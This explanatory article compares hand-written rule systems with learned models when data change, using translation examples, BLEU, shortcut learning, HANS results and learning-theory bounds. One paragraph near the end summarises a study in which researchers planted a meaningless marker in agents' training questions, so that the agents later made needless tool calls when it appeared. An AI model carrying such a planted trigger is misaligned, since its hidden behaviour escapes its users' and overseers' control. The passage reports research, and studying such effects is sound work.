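# Hand-Engineered Rules and Learned Models When Data Structure or Noise Changes

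## Rule systems, learned models and the ways data can change

A computer system that translates text or reads invoices can use dictionaries, grammars and rules written by people, or it can learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its answers are close enough to the correct ones. Both approaches work well when the data in use resemble the data the builders worked with. Often the data differ, as when a translator trained on news articles is given medical leaflets, or a supplier redesigns its invoice. Researchers call any such difference a distribution shift, and they disagree about which kind of system handles it better.

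The disagreement matters to anyone who uses a system on data it was not built for, because the available test scores usually come from the old data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) explains that training reduces the average error on examples from one source. The usual theory then guarantees low error on new examples from that source, but the guarantee no longer holds if the source changes. In one of Michel's examples, a translation system turned "good morning" into "attack them" because of a difference in dialect.

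### One sentence through a rule-based translator

Translation is useful for comparing the approaches because engineers have built translators using all the main ones. One example is translating the English sentence "The green cats sleep" into Spanish with Apertium, an open-source platform that began in Spain in 2004. In 2020, its translators on one Catalan website handled 4.6 million requests a month from Spanish to Catalan alone. Apertium is rule-based, meaning its decisions follow rules and dictionaries written by people. Swanson (2023), in *Apertium*, describes a chain of 5 to 12 modules, each of which reads a stream of text and writes a new one for the next.

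The first module in the chain looks up each word in an English dictionary and replaces it with a headword, a part of speech and some grammatical features, so "cats" becomes *cat, noun, plural*. "Sleep" gets two analyses, one as a noun and one as a verb. Another module chooses between them, and the verb is the sensible choice after a plural noun.

The next step uses a bilingual dictionary, which maps *cat* to *gato*, *green* to *verde* and *sleep* to *dormir*. The entry for *cat* covers only the headword and the part of speech, and the plural tag carries over unchanged. Where a word has several translations, further rules select one based on the neighbouring words. In Swanson's example, the English noun "power" becomes "poder" by default but "energía" if the word before it is "wind".

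The words are now Spanish, but the grammar is still English. A transfer rule matches an adjective followed by a noun, swaps them, and copies the noun's number onto the adjective. Similar rules make the article agree with *gato* and put the verb in the third person plural. Finally, a Spanish dictionary, run in reverse, turns headwords and features back into ordinary words and applies the vowel change that *dormir* undergoes in "duermen". The output is "Los gatos verdes duermen".

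Nobody has to have written about green cats before for this to work. The rule covers every adjective and noun in the dictionaries, in a parliamentary speech as much as in a children's book. It covers nothing else, though. If "cats" were missing from the dictionary, the translator would typically leave the word in English, and so a great deal hangs on coverage, the share of inputs for which the system has the rules and entries it needs. Word order can run out of coverage too. Khanna, Washington and colleagues (2021), in *Recent advances in Apertium*, report that the English–Spanish translator has more than 30 rules just for noun phrases with different numbers of articles and adjectives, because the standard transfer module matches only fixed sequences of adjacent words. Swapping a whole subject with its verb would take a rule for every sequence that can make up either one. (A newer module,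 which parses the sentence into a tree first, eases this.)

### The same sentence in a phrase-based and a neural system

A phrase-based statistical translator has no rule about adjectives. It has a phrase table, a long list of short word sequences with their translations and probabilities, which a program extracts from a large body of translated text. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, pick the output *e* for a source sentence *f* by maximising a product:

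p(f | e) × p_LM(e) × ω^length(e)

The first factor multiplies the probability of each phrase pair used by a term for how far the phrase has moved from its original place. This factor runs from output to source because the model starts from Bayes' rule. The second factor is a language model, which estimates how likely each output word is after the two before it. The last factor, in which ω is usually a little above 1, stops the system from favouring short output.

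If the training text contained "green cats" paired with "gatos verdes", a single table entry supplies the right words, order and agreement. If not, the system has to assemble the phrase from "green" and "cats", and it relies on the language model to score "gatos verdes" above "verdes gatos" or "gatos verde". Koehn and colleagues trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, where the phrase "green cats" is presumably rare.

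People designed the formula, chose its factors and wrote the procedure for extracting phrases, while the probabilities came from data. In a feature-engineered system like this one, people design the features or components and the weights are learned from data. More linguistic design did not always help. When Koehn and colleagues kept only phrases that form a grammatical unit, they lost over 80% of the phrase table and translation got worse. This restriction excludes pairs such as German "es gibt" and English "there is", neither of which is a grammatical unit. The test sentences came from the same parliamentary corpus as the training data, so the experiment did not test what happens when the data changes.

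A neural translator splits the English sentence into words and pieces of words and converts each piece into a list of numbers that reflects its context. It then writes the Spanish one piece at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next piece from the English sentence and the Spanish so far. After "Los gatos", the piece "verdes" should be far more probable than "verde". These probabilities come from millions of numbers adjusted during training, not from a dictionary, a phrase table or a hand-written rule. Such a translator is a learned model, meaning that it learns both its features and its decisions from examples, although people still choose the shape of the network, the training data and the definition of an error. Most current translators are language models that were pretrained, meaning trained on a very large and varied body of text before learning to translate. One such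 family is *Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Hunyuan team at the Chinese company Tencent, which covers 102 languages.

In *A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule-Based, Phrase-Based, and Neural MT Engines*, Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues (2017) tested all three types of system on the same German and English sentences. Each sentence tested one point of grammar or vocabulary, and a linguist marked only that point. For example, "Warum hörte Herr Muschler mit dem Streichen auf?" asks why Mr Muschler stopped painting, and splits the verb "aufhören" (to stop) across the sentence. Google's old phrase-based system produced "Why heard Mr Muschler on with the strike?" Google's neural system and Lucy, a commercial rule-based system, both translated the verb correctly as "stop", but still translated "Streichen" (painting) as "strike". The two phrase-based systems did better on the idiom "in den sauren Apfel beißen",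 which they translated as "bite the bullet", while all the others translated it literally as biting an apple.

From German to English, the rule-based system Lucy got 75% of the sentences right, Google's neural system 73% and its phrase-based predecessor 46%. Lucy's narrow lead comes from the mix of test sentences. Of the 777 sentences, 529 tested verb tenses and moods, and rule-based systems are built partly on verb paradigms. Lucy scored 91% on those, against 80% for neural Google. On the other 248 sentences, the published percentages work out at roughly 42% for Lucy and 58% for neural Google. Burchardt and colleagues say that the mix does not represent ordinary text and that they were not looking for an overall winner.

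### A difference of degree

Apertium's developers call it rule-based, but its original module for deciding whether a word like "sleep" is a noun or a verb was a hidden Markov model, a statistical tagger that learns from a corpus which parts of speech tend to follow which. Khanna and colleagues describe several more learned parts. For example, the Spanish "Encontré el pastel muy bueno" could mean "I found the cake very good" or "I found the very good cake". Apertium has hand-written rules for both readings, and an experimental module chooses between them using weights learned from text. A change in the data can therefore hurt a "rule-based" translator through its learned parts. A tagger that learned from newspapers may well mistag chat messages even if every rule and dictionary entry is still correct.

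Systems that use learned models can also have hand-designed parts. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to WMT, the yearly machine translation competition. Large language models do all the translating, but people designed the procedure they follow. The models are prompted to refine a translation repeatedly, which produces a pool of candidates. Models then compare every pair of candidates, and their votes decide the winner. On the previous year's test data, this clearly outperformed scoring each candidate separately.

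Some companies have run both kinds at once. In a 2026 Kommersant interview, *От точности к смыслу* ("From accuracy to meaning"), Nikolai Karpachev, who heads translation quality at the Russian technology company Yandex, said that its new neural model was better on average than its phrase-based system but on rare occasions hallucinated, producing fluent text unrelated to the source. So for a long time Yandex kept both and had a trained classifier choose between their outputs.

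Any comparison of "rules" with "learning" is therefore between systems that mix the two in different proportions. These systems still differ in how easily developers can trace errors. According to Apertium's *The shallow-transfer machine translation engine*, developers can read the text that passes between any two modules and so trace an error to the module that caused it. A neural network has no such readable stages.

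### Four ways the data can change

Most generally, a distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the training data, *p*, and that of the data in use, *q*. Michel gives this definition but calls it too broad. It includes changes that nobody could expect a system to handle, such as swapping the two answers in a yes-or-no task. Four narrower kinds of shift are more useful.

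A domain is a kind of text or data from one source, and the simplest shift is a move to a new domain. Michel's example is a translation model trained mostly on news that then has to translate social media comments. The task is the same, but the vocabulary and level of formality are different.

Structural change rearranges content without altering it. For example, a program that finds the total on an invoice by looking in the bottom right corner will miss it if a supplier moves it to a box at the top, even though every word and number is still on the page. New sentence patterns cause the same problem for a translation program whose rules depend on a certain word order.

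Input noise consists of errors in what the system receives. When a phone translates a photographed sign, the translator works on text that other software has read from the picture. *Hy-MT3* lists the errors in that text as misread characters, missing text and misplaced breaks.

Training noise is noise in the examples a model learns from. A collection of translations gathered from the web may pair an English sentence with the Spanish translation of a different sentence, and the model will learn from the pair anyway. Hand-written rules have no training examples to corrupt, but a dictionary writer's mistake does similar damage on a smaller scale.

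Michel also classifies shifts by how the probabilities change. In covariate shift, the inputs *x* change but the right answer for each input, p(y | x), does not, as when a word is misspelt but its meaning is obvious. In concept shift, the right answer itself changes, as when a new client's translators follow other conventions. No system, hand-engineered or learned, can get this right without some information about the new conventions. In sub-population shift, the data contain the same groups in different proportions. When the German test sentences include fewer verb paradigms, for example, Lucy falls behind neural Google, though neither system has changed.

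Real data seldom changes in only one way at a time. A social media comment containing "actualy" and "tbh" combines a new domain with input noise, and a single score on such comments cannot show how much each reduces performance.

### Measuring robustness

For most of the past two decades that single score, in translation, has been BLEU. It measures how many word sequences a system's output shares with a human reference translation. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) sets out the formula:

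BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of output that is shorter than the reference. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

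Suppose the reference translation is "Los gatos verdes duermen". The clumsy "Los verdes gatos duermen" matches it on all four words but on none of its three word pairs, so BLEU does reflect word order. But "Los gatos de color verde duermen", which is wordier but correct, matches on only three of its six words and one of its five word pairs. This can lower the scores of rule-based translators in particular, since a system that learned from the same sort of text as the references will tend to produce the same wording.

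BLEU is much less trusted than it used to be. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), subtitled "Stop Using BLEU", recommended neural metrics instead. *Hy-MT3* includes 2026 WMT figures in which a BLEU variant scored 0.57 for agreement with human judges on individual passages, while the best language models acting as judges scored about 0.74. The gap was much smaller for ranking whole systems, at 0.89 against 0.92. Older studies that rank translators by BLEU are therefore still worth reading, but large differences in their scores deserve more trust than small ones.

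Whatever the score, it can answer two questions that people easily confuse: how good a system is after the shift, and how much it has lost. Robustness concerns the loss. Here are two systems with invented scores out of 100:

| System | Before the shift | After the shift | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 points | 11% |
| B | 70 | 68 | 2 points | 3% |

B is more robust by either measure of the drop, but A is still the better choice because it is 12 points better on the new data. A paper that reported only the drops would make B look better.

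The drop still matters. A's errors have doubled from 10 in a hundred to 20, so an office that hired enough people to correct 10 now has too few. The data may also keep changing. If A lost another 10 points and B another 2 with each further step of the same size, A would lead by 70 to 66 after the second step and trail by 60 to 64 after the third. Real losses may be less regular, but such effects are why studies examine the drop. Research on Dutch parsers, for instance, has compared how much a change of domain affects different kinds of parser.

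Drops in score can also mislead. A system that scored poorly on the original data has fewer points to lose. A measure called effective robustness is meant to correct for this by comparing each system's score on the new data with the score predicted from its original result. The new data may also be harder, in which case even a system built for them would score below 90.

There are three competing views about what determines how well a system performs when its data changes. The first is that hand-built knowledge transfers better, because a rule of grammar or a law of physics stays true when the topic or the source changes. The second is that broadly trained models transfer better, because they have already trained on much of the variety that a shift can bring. The third is that the split between rules and learning explains little, and that other factors explain more, such as how good the system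 was before the shift and how well its knowledge or data cover the new case.

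## The case for hand-built knowledge

The Spanish rule that puts "verdes" after "gatos" holds in restaurant reviews as well as in parliamentary speeches. A neural translator learns only from sentences, and many different patterns can give the right answers on the same collection of sentences. Some of these patterns hold for Spanish in general and others only for that collection, and the training score does not show which are which. The main argument that hand-built knowledge transfers better is that a learned model carries both kinds of pattern into a new domain, whereas a grammarian would have left out the accidental ones.

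The same reasoning applies outside grammar. On an invoice, the net amount plus tax equals the total, wherever the supplier prints the figures. Supporters of this view can accept that a learned model often scores higher on the original data, and that missing rules and dictionary entries cause errors in a rule-based system on any data. They claim only that a rule-based system's performance drops less when the data changes.

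### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a more exact version of this argument. Imagine building the same kind of predictor many times, each time from a fresh sample. Bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and variance measures how widely the separate predictions scatter around that average. The expected squared error is then:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

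No predictor can remove the error due to noise. A fixed rule has no variance because it does not depend on a sample, but it usually has some bias. A flexible model tends to have less bias but more variance.

Suppose a taxi trip takes 5 minutes plus 2 minutes per kilometre. A dispatcher's rule of thumb is 2 minutes plus 2 minutes per kilometre, which is always 3 minutes short. A rival model is the straight line through two timed trips, of 1 km and 3 km. Each timing is independently 2 minutes too long or 2 minutes too short, with equal probability.

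For a trip of 2 km, the line's error is the average of the two timing errors: 2, 0, 0 or −2 minutes. For a trip of 9 km, it is four times the second timing error minus three times the first, which comes to 2, 14, −14 or −2 minutes. Squaring and averaging gives these results, leaving out the noise in future trips:

| Predictor | Squared error at 2 km | Squared error at 9 km |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's rule (all bias) | 9 | 9 |
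| Fitted line (all variance) | 2 | 100 |

The fitted line is better on trips like those it was fitted to and far worse on long ones. This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that data are scarce. With 100 timed trips at each distance, the line's variance at 9 km would fall from 100 to 1, and the line would be more accurate than the rule there too. The second is that the dispatcher has the right time per kilometre. A rule of 4 minutes plus 1 minute per kilometre gives the same answer at 2 km but is 10 minutes short at 9 km, a squared error of 100.

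Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this analysis to the neural networks of the time. They concluded that the fundamental challenges were "about representation rather than learning per se". This conclusion is close to the case for hand-built knowledge, although designers can also build a representation into a network.

### Small gains and changing customers

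Hand (2006) argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that complex classifiers outperform simpler ones by small margins, and that changes in the data easily outweigh those margins.

To measure how much the best methods improved on a simple one, Hand chose ten data sets at random and compared the best published error rate for each with that of linear discriminant analysis. This method, from 1936, adds up weighted measurements and compares the sum with a threshold. On one data set, always guessing the most common class had an error rate of 76%, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method thus achieved (76 − 8.3)/(76 − 1.4), or about 91%, of the best method's improvement over guessing. Across the ten sets, this share ranged from 85% to 100%. The measure makes the gap look small, since 8.3% is still nearly six times as many errors as 1.4%. Hand acknowledges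 this, but replies that small differences in error rate may vanish once the data changes.

His evidence comes from unsecured two-year loans at a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He fitted two classifiers to every second customer among the first 5,000 to predict who would turn out to be a bad customer. One was the linear method, and the other was a decision tree, which sorts customers through a series of questions. He then applied both to the alternate customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead faded from around the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years to learn how the first 5,000 loans turned out, and by then it was considering roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree would have gone into service just as its advantage was disappearing.

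However, both classifiers learned from the same customers, so the result supports simple models over complex ones but doesn't show that rules beat learning. Another part of Hand's paper is more relevant to hand-written rules. Suppose a person picks several predictors, puts them on a common scale and adds them up with equal weights. The correlation between this sum and any other weighted sum (with no negative weights) is at least the smallest row average in the table of correlations between the predictors. For three predictors that each correlate at 0.8 with the other two, that is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.87. An equal-weight scorecard would then rank customers much as a fitted one does, without any fitting, although someone would still have to know which predictors to include.

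Other statisticians were only partly persuaded. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that overhyped methods can still be important progress, and Hand, in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances. Hand also accepted Friedman's example of software that reads handwritten zip codes, but supposed that zip codes change little over time. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, gave more evidence for simple classifiers but noted that analysts can compare classifiers without knowing the future mix of classes or how serious each kind of error will be, so uncertainty about those need not erase a small advantage. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected a wide range of cases in which complex models failed. The only comparison over time in Hand's paper is the one from the bank, which is weak support for a general law.

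### Shortcuts

Hand's tree lost its lead because it had learned details that did not last. A learned model can also get its main pattern wrong and still pass every test on the original data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues collected many examples in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). One network recognised cows well on grass but not on a beach, because it had relied on the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

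Grass and metal tokens are shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned these positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A person writing a rule for stars would presumably have mentioned their points. But nobody has a good hand-written rule for recognising cows, and Geirhos and colleagues say that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people turn to learning.

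Grammar suits rules better. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies grammar through the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", even though the second sentence contains every word of the first. A model could ignore the grammar and answer "follows" whenever the words overlap. In MNLI, the standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, this shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261.

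McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test by writing 30 sentence templates and generating 1,000 sentence pairs from each. The second sentence always reuses words from the first, but it follows from the first in only half of the pairs. The test covers three versions of the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows because of this overlap. In one, the two sentences simply share words. In another, the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as when "The actor danced" is wrongly inferred from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the last, it is a complete grammatical unit within the first, as when "The artist slept" is wrongly inferred from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

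They trained four models on MNLI. DA ignored word order, ESIM read words in sequence, SPINN received a grammatical tree of each sentence, and BERT was the only one with pretraining. All four scored between 93% and 100% on the pairs where the second sentence does follow. The last three columns below give their accuracy on the pairs where it does not, for which guessing would score 50%:

| Model | MNLI test | Word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
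|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Linguists got 97% of a sample of HANS right and crowd workers 76%, so the sentences were not unreasonably hard. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the first sentence entailed the second. BERT had the relevant grammar, since earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. Yet it got 0% on the HANS pairs that simply swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the MNLI training data, which rarely required the models to use the grammar they had learned.

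McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training set. BERT then scored 100% in every category, with no loss on MNLI. When they held some templates back, BERT rose from 22% to 98% on one unseen type, in which somebody only says that something happened, but stayed at 0% on passives. They remarked that a model with hand-coded rules might do well on HANS, but they did not build one. The experiment is strong evidence that learned models took a shortcut, but much weaker evidence that rules would have transferred.

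In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Scores on subject–object swaps varied widely between runs, from 0% to 66.2%, although every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own test data.

### How later models do

HANS is no longer much of a challenge for the strongest models. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested chat models on part of it, with no examples in the prompt. On the pairs that BERT had failed, GPT-4 scored 100% for word overlap, 73.5% for unbroken stretches and 80% for grammatical units. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a weaker model of the period, scored 42%, 6% and 1%. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested models that had only been pretrained. These did poorly on HANS with no examples but much better with even one, and larger models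 did better than smaller ones. Memorisation probably doesn't explain these results, since the team found almost no HANS text in the training data of two similar models it had built.

More recent tests of formal reasoning support the same conclusion. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 models scored above 95% at judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion was believable. However, BERT trained in the old way still fails on difficult word-overlap pairs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a score of 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on those pairs.

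Shortcuts have not disappeared from newer systems. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MNLI sentences with the nouns deleted, which removes much of their content. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, GPT-4o 56% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49%. This suggests that the newer models rely less on leftover cues, but on another inference dataset, RTE, RoBERTa kept only 19% and GPT-4o 48%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents, models that can call tools such as a search engine. Researchers planted a meaningless marker in factual questions during training, and the agents later made needless searches on maths problems that contained it. A marker planted in maths problems, meant to trigger needless use of code, had almost no effect.

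### A theorem about changing domains

Learning theory might seem to offer rules a firmer advantage. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. Their example is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users (the source domain, S) and then has to work for a new user (the target domain, T). For every classifier *h* in a set *H* of possible classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ:

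ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates in the target and source domains.
- d_HΔH is the divergence. For any two classifiers in *H*, compare how often they disagree in the source domain with how often they disagree in the target domain. The divergence is twice the largest such difference, here estimated from unlabelled examples.
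- The square-root term allows for error in that estimate. It shrinks as the number of examples from each domain, m′, grows, and it rises with *d*, a measure of how flexible the set *H* is.
- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in *H* achieves. If it is large, nothing in *H* works well in both domains.

A learned model is chosen from a very large set *H*, so its divergence term can be large. For a finished rule set *r*, *H* contains only *r*. The rule set can only be compared with itself, and it never disagrees with itself, so the divergence between any two domains is zero. The divergence doesn't need to be estimated, and the square-root term also disappears.

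This looks like a proof that rules are immune to a change of domain, until one works out λ. The best classifier in a set of one is *r*, so λ = ε_S(r) + ε_T(r), and the bound becomes:

ε_T(r) ≤ 2ε_S(r) + ε_T(r)

The theorem guarantees only that the rules' error in the new domain is at most that same error plus another amount. If a rule set makes 5% errors on speeches and 40% on chat messages, the theorem guarantees that 40% is at most 50%. It would still hold if the rules failed on every message, so it doesn't limit their error. A simpler theorem in the same paper does limit the error of any single classifier, but it uses the overall difference between the two domains and applies equally to rules and learned models.

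So the mathematics does not guarantee rules an advantage simply because they are hand-written. Any advantage comes from rules that describe something true in both domains, and only tests on the new data can show whether they do. When they do, performance should drop less for rules than for learned models. This should hold for a new text type with the same grammar, a new invoice layout on which the figures still add up, and weather outside the training range that obeys the same physics. It should not hold when a new client wants different conventions, because the regularity that the rules describe has then changed. Taken literally, the prediction also covers misspelt words, since a typing error does not change Spanish grammar, even though Apertium will not find the misspelt word in its dictionary.

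## The case for learning from broad data

The misspelt word that Apertium cannot find illustrates a general problem. People who write rules can prepare only for cases they think of, and data from a new source contain many that they did not. According to the second view, rules are therefore brittle and broadly trained models are robust.

### Expert systems and unforeseen cases

The complaint dates from the 1980s, when many of the best-known AI programs were expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually gave no sign when they reached its limits.

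One of his examples was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms and laboratory results, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. Within its field it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists.

Outside that field, MYCIN could fail with or without warning. If a doctor entered a bacterium identified after MYCIN was finished, the program returned "unrecognized response", and the doctor knew to look elsewhere. But MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, and none about death. If the doctor reported cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that.

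*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) shows why such gaps are hard to close. It gives the example of a rule that if a doctor asks "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the patient has x. The rule fails when a patient lies, perhaps about insanity in the family. The rule's writer can add an "unless" condition listing things people lie about, but the list will be incomplete and will need updating as customs change. Patients also misunderstand questions and misremember answers. The rule looked complete only because human readers already know about doctors, patients and interviews. The program has none of that background, so the rule's terms mean no more to it than arbitrary labels such as "F083" and "F002".

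Their remedy was to write more knowledge by hand. They planned to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles, along with the common sense needed to understand them, and then some 30,000 more by copying and editing. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that the project reached about 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, without the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting. This is good evidence against encoding general knowledge by hand, but weaker evidence against hand-building a translator like Apertium, which needs the dictionaries and grammar of two languages and can do without most general knowledge.

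### How small gaps add up

Even a narrow rule system can have trouble with coverage, because a single sentence needs many rules and dictionary entries. Suppose it needs *n* of them, and each is present with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance that the system has everything it needs is then:

P(sentence fully covered) = cⁿ

When a sentence needs 20 entries and coverage is 99%, about 82% of sentences are fully covered. If a new domain lowers coverage to 97%, that share falls to about 54%. For sentences that need 40 entries, it falls from 67% to 30%. If rule systems behave this way, their performance could drop sharply in a new domain even though every rule is still true.

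The calculation overstates the harm from missing entries for two reasons. First, missing entries tend to cluster. A sentence with one obscure drug name often has another, so more of the other sentences are unaffected. Second, a sentence with a missing entry may still be usable. Apertium leaves an unknown word in the source language and translates the rest, and other systems guess the word's part of speech or fall back on a partial parse.

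A neural translator has no comparable threshold. It can break an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, and it always produces output, though the output may be wrong. A hallucination is also harder to notice than an English word left untranslated in a Spanish sentence.

### Thurmair's 68 sentences

*Comparing Rule-based and Statistical MT Output* (Thurmair, 2004) compares a rule-based translator with a statistical one on German text from the software company SAP. A team in Aachen trained the statistical system on about a million words of this material. The rule-based system was a commercial product from linguatec, Thurmair's employer, and was tuned only by adding 20 dictionary entries. The test used the 68 sentences from a held-out part of the SAP text that were 14 words long, counting punctuation marks as words, and contained no words unknown to the statistical system.

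A "grammatical" translation was correct and conveyed the content, an "understandable" one conveyed it despite errors, and a "wrong" one made no sense without the German.

| Translator | Grammatical | Understandable | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 16 (24%) | 31 (46%) | 21 (31%) |
| Rule-based | 30 (44%) | 24 (35%) | 14 (21%) |

Thurmair concluded that the rule-based system was less robust because it either found a parse (a full grammatical analysis) and translated well, or failed. For example, when a German sentence was missing its subject, the statistical system still produced a readable line beginning "returns a list of the key fields", while the rule-based system moved the verb to the end and produced "which are enough for certain choice criteria delivers".

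His counts fit that description only loosely. The rule-based system had 24 translations in the middle category and fewer wrong ones than the other system. Two thirds of its wrong translations came from choosing the wrong word, which leaves about five for failed parses and everything else. The sample is also so small that the rule-based system's lead in translations that were at least understandable, 54 to 47, could easily be chance.

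In the study, about 60 of the roughly 860 words in the test were missing from the rule-based dictionary at first, so coverage was 93%. At that rate, the formula predicts that only 40% of the sentences would have every word in the dictionary. With 20 words added to the dictionary, the prediction rises to 55%, yet 79% of the translations were at least understandable. Evidently, sentences with missing words were often still understandable.

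The rule-based system did better even though only the statistical system had been trained on the domain being translated, which is awkward for the second view. A supporter could fairly answer that a million words from one company is far from broad data. Thurmair himself complained that a statistical translator had to be retrained for each new domain.

### What breadth adds

The taxi example shows that data covering a wider range can improve a learned model even when the number of examples stays the same. The fitted line did badly on a 9 km trip because its two timed trips were only 1 km and 3 km long. If they had been 1 km and 17 km long, with timing errors of the same size, a 9 km trip would lie halfway between them. The line's expected squared error on that trip would fall from 100 to 2, compared with 9 for the dispatcher's rule. On a 50 km trip, however, the line's expected squared error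 would be about 55, and the rule would again be more accurate.

With broad training data, a translator or classifier interpolates between familiar cases where it would otherwise have to extrapolate. In terms of Ben-David's theorem, broad data can reduce the divergence between the source and target domains.

The best-known argument for very large data came from the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They compared the Brown Corpus, a million words of English with hand-corrected labels, to word counts Google took from a trillion words of unfiltered web pages. The web text was unlabeled and full of spelling and grammatical errors, but they judged that its size outweighed these flaws because it captured even very rare usage. A phrase that occurs once in ten billion words will almost certainly be missing from the Brown Corpus, while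 a trillion words should contain about a hundred examples. Together, such rare phrases make up a good deal of what people write.

Halevy and colleagues therefore recommended memorising specific phrases and adding general rules only where they help, as with dates and numbers. They wrote that for many tasks, a billion or so examples come close to "a closed set" of everything the system will need. They cited a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs, which did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on but quite well with millions. Hand-coding looked impractical by comparison, since one project that successfully encoded a chemistry textbook cost $10,000 a page.

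All of this evidence concerns accuracy and coverage, and none of it comes from training a system on one source and testing it on another. The conclusion about robustness also depends on the argument that, if the set really is closed, nothing in a new domain will be new to the system. The errors in web text might even help, since a model trained on misspelt words is better prepared for them.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, gives the best reason to doubt that the set is closed. Some words and patterns are so much more frequent than others that almost any large sample covers the common ones but misses a long tail of rare ones. A phrase that occurs once in ten trillion words has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a trillion. Developers cannot tell which patterns are missing, and new ones keep appearing. This argument seems right,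 but it does not favor hand-written rules, because rule writers face the same long tail and have to enter it by hand.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever cheaper computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and search or learning on a larger scale eventually does better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern some 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge.

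These examples show higher performance on a fixed task. The chess program played every game under the same rules, so its victory is not evidence of how well it would have played under different ones. Sutton's essay offers no evidence about distribution shift, although people often read it as a case for learning in general.

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton said that general methods had "just totally won", but also that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well". Gradient descent is the usual procedure for adjusting a network's numbers during training. Sutton objects, as supporters of hand-built knowledge do, that nothing in it favours the patterns that carry over to new data. When models do generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept trying things until something worked.

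The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that language models seemed to be generalising more widely, since earlier ones could hardly do basic maths problems and newer ones could solve the varied problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what these models have trained on. He added that a problem with only one solution does not test generalisation, because any model that solves it must find that solution. His first objection is weaker for problems that nobody had solved before, since their solutions could not have been in the training data.

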